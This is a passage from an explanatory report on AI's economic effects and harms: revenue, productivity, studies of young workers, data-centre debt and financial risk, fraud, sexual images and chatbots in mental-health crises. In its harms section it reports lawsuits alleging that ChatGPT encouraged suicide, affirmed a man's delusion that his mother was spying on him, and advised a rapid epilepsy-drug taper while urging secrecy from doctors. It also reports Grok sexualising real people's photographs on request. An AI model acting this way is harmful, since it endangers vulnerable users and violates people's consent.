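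These figures weaken the case that AI is an oversold product with limited uses. Customers are paying far more than they did a year ago, and their payments nearly cover the company's costs. The figures do not show whether the industry's investment will pay off, which depends on future revenue.

This revenue also cannot simply be added to GDP. Most of it comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text they process, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. For an insurer that uses Claude to handle claims, Claude is an input, like electricity, and the price of the insurance already includes its cost. Even the full $16.3 billion, which includes sales outside the United States, is only about 0.1% of American GDP over the same six months.

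Revenue measures what buyers are willing to pay for AI, which is the minimum benefit they expect from it. Some of those expectations will turn out to be wrong. A company that has ordered its staff to use AI will pay for tokens whether or not the work improves, and revenue includes that spending in either case.

Buyers can also gain much more than they pay. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its actual price. In a hypothetical case, someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but uses the free version gets $30 of surplus a month, and none of it enters GDP. If 100 million people each got a hypothetical $10 of surplus a month, the total would be $12 billion a year. To estimate actual surplus, researchers usually ask people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a month, and the answers are sensitive to how the question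 is asked. Consumer surplus also leaves out harm to third parties, and it can miss harm to users, such as a student who values an essay-writing tool highly but learns less by using it.

### The national figures

US businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the quarter's annualised productivity growth as 3.6%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

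AI probably accounts for little of that improvement of 0.7 percentage points a year. ChatGPT appeared about three years into the period, and fewer than one American firm in four now reports using AI. AI would have to produce Acemoglu's unadjusted ten-year gain of 0.7% every year to explain the whole improvement. The comparison is rough, because the Bureau's measure is output per hour, which also rises when firms give workers more equipment, including data centres.

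A small effect would not show up in these statistics. Spread evenly over ten years, a gain of 0.7% is 0.07 percentage points a year. The Bureau has just revised its growth estimate for a single quarter by ten times that amount, from 1.4% to 2.1%. A larger effect may still come. He and colleagues point to research on the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and trained their staff. If AI follows the same pattern, the gain of 3.6% over ten years in the illustrative case would add about 0.36 percentage points a year. That would be enough to show up in the national figures after several years, though economists would still have to separate it from the effects of other changes.

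## Could AI cause mass unemployment or a financial crisis?

AI could do serious economic damage without malfunctioning or being misused. Employers might need far fewer people if it works very well, and the companies and lenders that pay for its data centres could lose enormous sums if it earns less than investors expect. Both could happen together, because AI could replace workers cheaply while competition between its makers kept profits low.

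### How automation adds or removes jobs

Most occupations are bundles of tasks, and AI usually takes over only some of them. Whether employment in the occupation then falls depends on how much more of its output people buy once it becomes cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by a share s, labour is the only cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. Economists describe the customers' response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. Employment then changes by this factor:

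(1 − s)^(1 − ε)

If AI halves the time a translator needs for each document and ε is 0.5, sales rise by 41% but employment falls by 29%. If ε is 1.5, the same technology nearly triples sales and raises employment by 41%.

If AI can do the whole job, s is 1 and the formula gives zero employment however much people buy. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and multiplies their productivity. A month later, in June 2026, he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The remaining work can expand to fill people's time only if there is a part of the job that AI still cannot do and that employers still want a person to do.

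### The missing young workers

The best-known evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns Americans aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to AI and divides them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most susceptible groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most susceptible groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% a year earlier.

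Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, so the 19% gap does not mean that AI eliminated nearly a fifth of young people's jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss them more often.

One result does point towards AI. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them, and showed no such pattern where people use it to assist their own work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that they have not estimated a causal effect, and three of their own checks give reason for caution:

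- Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Education might be the real cause, for instance if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. It might also be the channel through which AI works, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books.
- Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Of the 30-point relative fall since mid-2020, about 13 points only undid that boom.
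- In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the ADP records it was 13.2 points over a comparable period.

The last check is the most troubling because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs. However, the government survey data end in 2024, and the gap in the payroll data has kept growing since then.

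Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, measured unemployment rather than missing jobs, using the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. Among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study, 7.3% were unemployed in the summer of 2026, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). In earlier summers the rate had ranged from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2024. The young graduates' rate did not rise significantly compared with the rate for older graduates or for young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

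These results can both be right. If a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer now sells phones, the payroll data show one fewer worker in an occupation exposed to AI, but the household survey still counts the graduate as employed. The survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren measured each college major's exposure to AI based on the occupations its recent graduates usually enter. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. The unemployment rate doesn't capture lower pay, so graduates' earnings are a better guide to this kind of loss.

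That would be diffuse harm if AI caused it, and the billion-dollar threshold for large-scale harm is not hard to reach in a labour market this big. If 200,000 graduates who would have earned $50,000 each earned 13% less, they would lose $1.3 billion in the first year. The number of graduates and the $50,000 salary are invented for illustration. The evidence does not settle how much AI is to blame.

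### Is remote work to blame?

Many jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. A manager may be reluctant to hire a beginner who needs close supervision if the two will rarely be in the same room, so remote work could reduce junior hiring in the same occupations where AI could reduce it.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this idea on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. In a calculation that included both, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

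Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. AI cannot have started that decline, though it could have prolonged it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar test on the payroll data, and adjusting for remote work reduced their 18-point gap only to 15 points. Exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They still found an AI effect when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, so they attribute the disagreement mainly to the data. Lambert and Schindler relied on online professional profiles and job advertisements.

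Other researchers lean towards remote work as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask in which new workers in these occupations earned less, while AI exposure had no consistent negative effect. Remote work probably accounts for part of the fall, especially its beginning. But it is a less plausible explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026, long after the shift to working from home.

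### Evidence from inside firms

Most of these studies infer AI's influence from a worker's occupation or degree, but data on who uses AI allow a more direct test. In the 2025 version of their research, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not. They found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours by 2024, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

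This is stronger evidence about cause than any of the American studies, but it concerns the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. It is weak evidence about the effects of agents, or about young people who never got into the occupation. Humlum has since cited newer American figures covering more than 21,000 firms up to early 2026. At the companies that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after adoption, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Fast-growing firms have more money for both software and new staff, so the figure doesn't show that AI created those jobs, but it is evidence against the idea that heavy users of AI have generally stopped hiring beginners.

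Anthropic is a more extreme case. Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors now make up a smaller share of its technical hires. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all staff in technical departments, since early 2025. In a company survey in April 2026, about one in three machine learning managers and one in five software engineering managers said that AI had led them to recruit fewer people.

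A group's share of a workforce can fall while its headcount rises. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees fell from 61% of its workforce to 56%. If an imaginary company with those percentages grew from 1,000 employees to 3,000, and junior staff fell from 21% of its technical employees to 14%, the number of junior technical staff would still rise from about 128 to 235.

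Anthropic's employees have also become a bottleneck for their own agents. According to Financial Express, an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours a week to read everything their Claude sessions produce, and a week has only 168. This helps explain why the company still recruits despite using agents so heavily, and why it now looks for judgement more than technical expertise. The managers' answers are unusually direct evidence that AI changed hiring decisions at one firm. But there is no similar firm without AI to compare it with, and few companies could imitate one that sells the technology and is growing this fast.

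### What mass displacement would look like

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 20% unemployment would mean about 34 million out of work. A change that large would show up in several economic statistics at once.

| American series | Under mass displacement | Recent figure |
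|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Rises fast and stays high | 4.2% in June 2026 |
| Employment at all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations | Falls sharply | Up about 4% since November 2022, against 6% for all occupations |
| Rate at which people leave or lose exposed jobs | Rises | Has fallen since 2022 |
| Unemployment among recent graduates | Moves well above its usual range | 7.3% in summer 2026, within the range since 2022 |
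| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs | Falls, and the fall spreads to older workers | Down about 11%, with no comparable fall among older workers |
| Workers' share of business output | Falls | 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947 |

None of the broad employment series shows mass displacement. The first figure comes from Fortune, the graduate figure from Infobae, and the last from Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026). The rest come from the ADP records.

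Even on the pessimistic assumptions that AI caused the whole 21-percentage-point gap in the payroll data and that nobody found other work, the missing jobs amount to a modest share of all employment, less than 1.2%. The two most exposed groups accounted for about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so a 21-point gap in those groups is about 12% of the age group's jobs. That age group makes up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

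The fall in workers' share of output fits the feared pattern better, but that share has drifted down since about 2000, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. AI may still hurt pay before it hurts employment. Black Enterprise reports that an analysis by the investment firm Apollo found inflation-adjusted pay grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in occupations highly exposed to AI after 2023, with no significant effect on jobs. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence of this effect on pay yet, but he also expects AI to hurt wages more than employment.

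Past forecasts of mass job loss have a poor record. Anthropic cites an influential study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that treats vulnerable tasks as lost jobs. It is less reassuring about AI, because displaced workers usually find work by moving to tasks that machines cannot do, and the range of tasks AI can do keeps widening. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect on graduates to be detectable, and they warn that later graduates could fare worse.

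### From data centres to debt

AI could cause a financial crisis without first causing mass unemployment. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Much of that money goes into data centres and their specialised chips.

Spending on AI data centres has to earn a return fairly quickly, because chips age fast. If companies spend $500 billion in one year, half on chips that last five years and half on buildings and power equipment that last twenty, the assets lose $62.5 billion of value a year. An 8% return on the investment requires another $40 billion a year at first. That year's spending must therefore bring in about $100 billion a year after running costs. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the same data centres also run online advertising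 and ordinary business software, but it shows how much growth companies are counting on.

When a company pays for AI infrastructure from its own profits, disappointing returns mainly hurt its shareholders, but borrowing spreads the losses to lenders. In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt.

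Some of that debt is hard to see. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to build a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta rents the site. The first lease lasts only four years, although Meta has guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves. The investors who bought the venture's bonds depend on demand for computing many years from now.

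Contracts between AI companies can spread financial trouble in the same way. According to press reports in September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from the software company Oracle over roughly five years. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the capacity. If OpenAI didn't earn enough to pay, Oracle could lose the main customer for that capacity and still owe the debt.

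### From share prices to the wider economy

Changes in the value of AI companies also affect people who never chose to invest in them. The Bank of England noted in October 2025 that the five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, the highest share in 50 years. All five had large stakes in AI. A saver with $100,000 in a fund that follows the index would have about $30,000 in those five. If their shares halved and the rest fell by 10%, she would lose about $22,000.

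Anthropic's proposed share offering would add to this exposure. Private investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, more than 80 times its 2025 revenue. Such a valuation applies the price of a few shares to all of them. If a company sells 5% of its shares for $50 billion, the whole company is valued at $1 trillion. If the share price then halves, shareholders lose $500 billion on paper, ten times the cash that the buyers put in. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing. If Anthropic's business collapsed, they would lose a customer as well as part of their investment.

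A fall in share prices damages the wider economy when people who feel poorer spend less, and when companies cancel projects that had provided work for builders and equipment makers. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion. If they cut their spending by three cents for every dollar lost, demand would fall by $600 billion, about 2% of American GDP.

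Whether a recession of this kind becomes a financial crisis depends on how it affects lenders. An insurer or private credit fund that loses money on data-centre loans may have to sell other assets, which lowers their prices and causes losses for others who hold them. If banks have lent to those funds, or hold the same assets, they may cut credit to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. The Bank of England said in its December 2025 report that a fall in share prices could threaten financial stability, partly because of the growing links between AI companies and credit markets.

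### The dot-com precedent

The closest precedent is the boom in internet and telecommunications companies that ended in 2000. Investors correctly expected the internet to transform business but misjudged how soon it would make money and which companies would profit. Telecommunications firms borrowed to lay far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78%, and shares lost roughly $5 trillion in value. The telecommunications company WorldCom, which had also committed a large accounting fraud, went bankrupt in July 2002 with $107 billion in assets, then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

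The wider economy suffered much less. The 2001 recession lasted eight months, although unemployment rose from 3.9% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in June 2003. Shareholders and bondholders bore most of the losses, and the main banks survived. The housing bust a few years later did far more damage because heavily indebted banks held so many of the bad loans. Unemployment doubled from 5% in December 2007 to 10% in October 2009.

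Official estimates for AI have been closer to the first case. In January 2026 the IMF calculated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points. That is roughly $470 billion of lost output in a year, based on a world economy of around $117 trillion. The downturn would be mild by historical standards, but the loss would still be hundreds of times the threshold for large-scale harm.

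### Reasons to expect a milder outcome

Defenders of the spending point out that many dot-com companies had hardly any sales, while AI revenue is growing very fast. Anthropic's growth shows how quickly an alarming ratio of valuation to sales can improve. Its February valuation of $380 billion would be less than 12 times annual sales at the pace of its revenue in the first half of 2026. But investors have since raised the valuation too, and the new data centres are a bet on further growth, so revenue could double and still fall short of what lenders were counting on.

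Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world, so they can absorb years of poor returns on AI without failing. Few telecommunications firms could do that in 2001. These profits protect the banks that lend to the four companies directly, but they do much less to protect investors in smaller data-centre operators, or lenders who rely on a single AI company to keep paying its rent. Some of the profits also depend on the AI boom. Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025 included a gain of $9.5 billion from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic.

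A fall in AI shares could therefore realistically cost the world economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and this is a more immediate risk than mass unemployment. A repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would also require heavy losses at banks, or at funds that banks have financed. How likely that is depends on who holds the data-centre debt, but private lenders disclose much less about their loans than banks do.

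## What harm has the ordinary use of AI already done?

AI has already led to fraud, abusive images and dangerous advice, mostly through ordinary products that people use in ordinary ways. Mass unemployment and a financial crash are still forecasts.

### Why a legal product can do great harm

The World Health Organization attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco, including about 1.6 million among non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke. People smoke roughly five trillion cigarettes a year, so there is about one death for every 700,000 cigarettes. The ratio is crude because today's deaths come from decades of past smoking. But it shows that an injury too small for a doctor to detect can kill millions when enough people repeat it, even if they use the product as its makers intend.

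Proof that smoking causes lung cancer came decades after cigarettes became popular. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their comparison of lung cancer patients with other hospital patients in 1950, and the US Surgeon General's report followed only in 1964. Doctors could not have proved the link from individual cases, because non-smokers get lung cancer too.

Simple software can also do damage. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much welfare. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefits. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits in the second half. The program would assign her A$500 for every fortnight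 of the year, treat that amount as undeclared income for the fortnights she was on benefits, and send her a bill. She would then have to prove the debt wrong, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

In 2021 a Federal Court judge put Robodebt's unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from families of people who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The calculation was simple division. It did so much damage because officials applied one bad assumption to hundreds of thousands of people and removed most of the human checks. AI may therefore cause large-scale harm even if, as sceptics say, its abilities are limited.

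### Fraud

The best official figures on harm from AI concern fraud. Americans reported $20.9 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of roughly a million complaints (about 2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). This was the first such count the FBI published, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

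Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Chatbots let a scammer hold thousands of conversations at once, and fake videos show celebrities recommending the scheme. Scams in which a caller imitates the voice of a relative in trouble get the most publicity, but they cost victims only about $5 million. People over 60 lost $352 million to AI-related crime, nearly two-fifths of the total.

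The $893 million is probably too low as a measure of fraud in which criminals used AI. Many victims never report a crime, and those who do may not know that a chatbot wrote the messages. The FBI also makes this point, noting that investment scams as a whole cost over $8 billion. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, multiplied the reported losses by about seven to allow for unreported crime, and estimated losses of $148.2 billion from all online crime and $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). These two figures should not be added together, because the FBI applies the label "AI-related" to complaints it already counts under another type of crime.

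It is harder to say how much of this money victims would have kept without AI. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia were already forcing trafficked workers to type such conversations by hand. Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, less than the 33% in 2024 or the 49% in 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT appeared. There is therefore no sign of a sudden AI-driven surge. But victims of AI-related investment scams lost an average of about $145,000, compared with about $118,000 for all investment scams. AI may make the scams more convincing, or people who lose more may describe the crime in more detail, including any use of AI.

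Even so, if the $6.3 billion estimate is roughly right, AI caused a billion dollars of losses in a year as long as about 16% of those losses would not have happened without AI. The estimate covers only one country.

### Sexual images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 3,443 AI videos, up from 13 a year earlier, which implies that the number of still images fell by about a third. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

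The Internet Watch Foundation's *Executive Summary IWF Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* lists 63,682 videos that the charity confirmed as criminal that year, and about 5% of them were AI videos. There is no equally clear figure for all abuse material, because the charity also confirmed 311,610 reports, each of which may contain many images or only a link. All these numbers cover only what analysts found, and offenders who run an open-weight model at home can make images that no analyst ever sees.

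Adults became targets on a much larger scale when a mainstream chatbot offered the same service. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X and edits pictures on request. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

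Three groups estimated how many of these were sexual:

| Who counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | AI models sorted 525,000 images; staff checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| AI Forensics | Analysis of more than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

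The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and used them to estimate a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a margin of roughly 20% either way. AI Forensics reports in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the Center's rate, but it includes images that were not sexual.

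None of these methods could establish consent, so an image would count as sexualised even if a woman had asked Grok to edit a photograph of herself to show her in a swimsuit. But if only a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

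X restricted the feature to some paying users on 8 January and later barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still produced sexual images in private. Users made most of these pictures by asking for them, without having to defeat any safeguards. X said during the episode that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

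### Chatbots and people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these rates into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. The same rates would then give about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week.

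These counts cover people in distress who use ChatGPT, including those it helped, those it made worse and those it did not affect. They do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, just as the number of people who call a suicide helpline does not measure how many the helpline harmed.

A chatbot's effect on these people is the difference between what happened to them and what would have happened without it. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, so among 900 million people at average risk, there would be about 81,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised that risk by 1%, it would cause about 800 deaths a year, far above the threshold for large-scale harm, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about as many. Neither effect would be visible in national statistics.

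OpenAI's published test results don't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of the company's standards. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Both figures measure what the model writes, not what users do afterwards. Multiplying the failure rate in these tests by the number of distressed users also wouldn't give the number of failures in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the error rates as "not representative of average production traffic".

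Lawsuits provide the most detailed evidence on individual deaths. By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 in a joint California proceeding, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. By October, it faced dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight state attorneys general who sued on 14 October have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states' suits are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones.

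The private suits make two kinds of claim. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The mother of Alice Carrier, who was 24, alleges among other things that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times and that OpenAI never alerted anybody. If that is true, OpenAI missed a chance to save her, but it does not show that she would have lived without the chatbot.

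Lawsuits allege harm to adults as well as teenagers. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes the suit over the death of Austin Gordon, who was 40. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let his estate's suit continue in April 2026. The ruling concerned whether the suit could run alongside one over his mother's death, and did not settle whether the chatbot caused any harm.

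A death from medical advice may be easier to trace. In January 2026, Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT about reducing her medication. Her parents allege that it wrote a schedule that took her from a full dose to nothing in about 25 days, and sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died about two days after her last dose. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and that the drug level in her body was about a fifth of the usual minimum, according to the complaint. Stopping epilepsy medication abruptly is known to be dangerous, so the physical link between the schedule and her death is strong. A court would still have to decide whether she would have stopped taking the drug anyway. OpenAI says the model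 involved is no longer available in ChatGPT.

### Wrong decisions, in offices and in war

The Dutch tax authority used a program that learned from past cases to choose which childcare benefit claims to examine. For years, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then demanded that parents repay whole years of benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. The cabinet resigned over this in January 2021. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, a total of at least €1.2 billion.

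The program influenced who received the demands, but a harsh law and officials who presumed guilt made them ruinous. Similar mistakes still happen with simpler tools. In 2025 Britain's tax authority suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had emigrated. Many had been on holiday, and the records did not include their return.

American health insurance shows how hard it is to tell how much harm is due to AI. Private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme refused about 4 million requests for treatment in 2024, according to KFF, a health policy research group. Patients appealed against roughly one refusal in nine and won about four-fifths of those appeals. This suggests that many refusals were wrong, although people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Insurers do not publish which refusals involved AI, so the figures cannot show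 whether software made more mistakes than the clerks and doctors it assisted.

Jacobin's Branko Marcetic cites a Bloomberg investigation of an American strike that killed scores of schoolgirls in Iran. Military staff had reportedly cut the time needed to choose targets from hours to a few minutes by feeding intelligence into Maven, a Palantir system, and had assumed that it would flag any errors. Marcetic holds AI "directly responsible" for such deaths, but his account supports the narrower conclusion that people skipped checks because they trusted software to make them.

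He also cites Israel's use of AI in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they knew that roughly 10% of the marks were wrong, which would mean up to 3,700 people. They also said they often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

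Nobody has published how many people died because the software wrongly marked someone as a target. Without the software, officers might have found fewer targets and bombed less, or bombed as much on worse information. Deaths in Gaza are many times the threshold for large-scale harm, but it is unknown how many of them AI caused.

### Persuasion

AI can clearly change people's minds in experiments. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the more impressive result, because changing an answer on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice.

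Votes are harder to change. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. AI seems to do better than advertisements, at least in experiments. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The version that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

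People in these experiments had agreed to take part and pay attention, which a real campaign cannot assume. To take hypothetical figures, if a campaign persuaded 1% of a state's five million voters to talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot changed the vote of 4% of them, the campaign would gain 2,000 votes. That is more than the 537-vote margin that decided Florida in 2000, but far too few to change most results. The effect would grow if people came to rely on a slanted chatbot for everyday political questions, because the campaign would no longer have to win their attention. There is no good evidence yet that AI has changed the result of a national election.

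### How researchers count AI incidents

Several public lists are meant to record all this harm. Volunteers and editors run the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a news report. The editors group reports of the same event into one incident. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 uses the database to report 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles automatically and uses AI to write the summaries.

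AI use grew much faster than the database's count, which rose 55% in a year. Daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans rose almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the database also covers cars, cameras and image generators. Still, growing use could raise the count every year even if each use of AI became safer.

Incidents also vary enormously in size. The Grok episode, with its millions of images, can be one entry, and so can a single faulty answer that made the news. A lawsuit against a famous company attracts press coverage, which leads to entries. There may be no entry for a benefits office that quietly turns away eligible people, or for a scam whose victim never learns that AI was involved. The lists therefore help identify kinds of harm, but they are nearly useless for measuring how much of each kind occurs.

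Records of AI harm can also contain mistakes about causation and consent. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry, describes all 3 million images in the higher estimate as non-consensual, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate had classified them only by what they showed.

### Where benefits can be measured too

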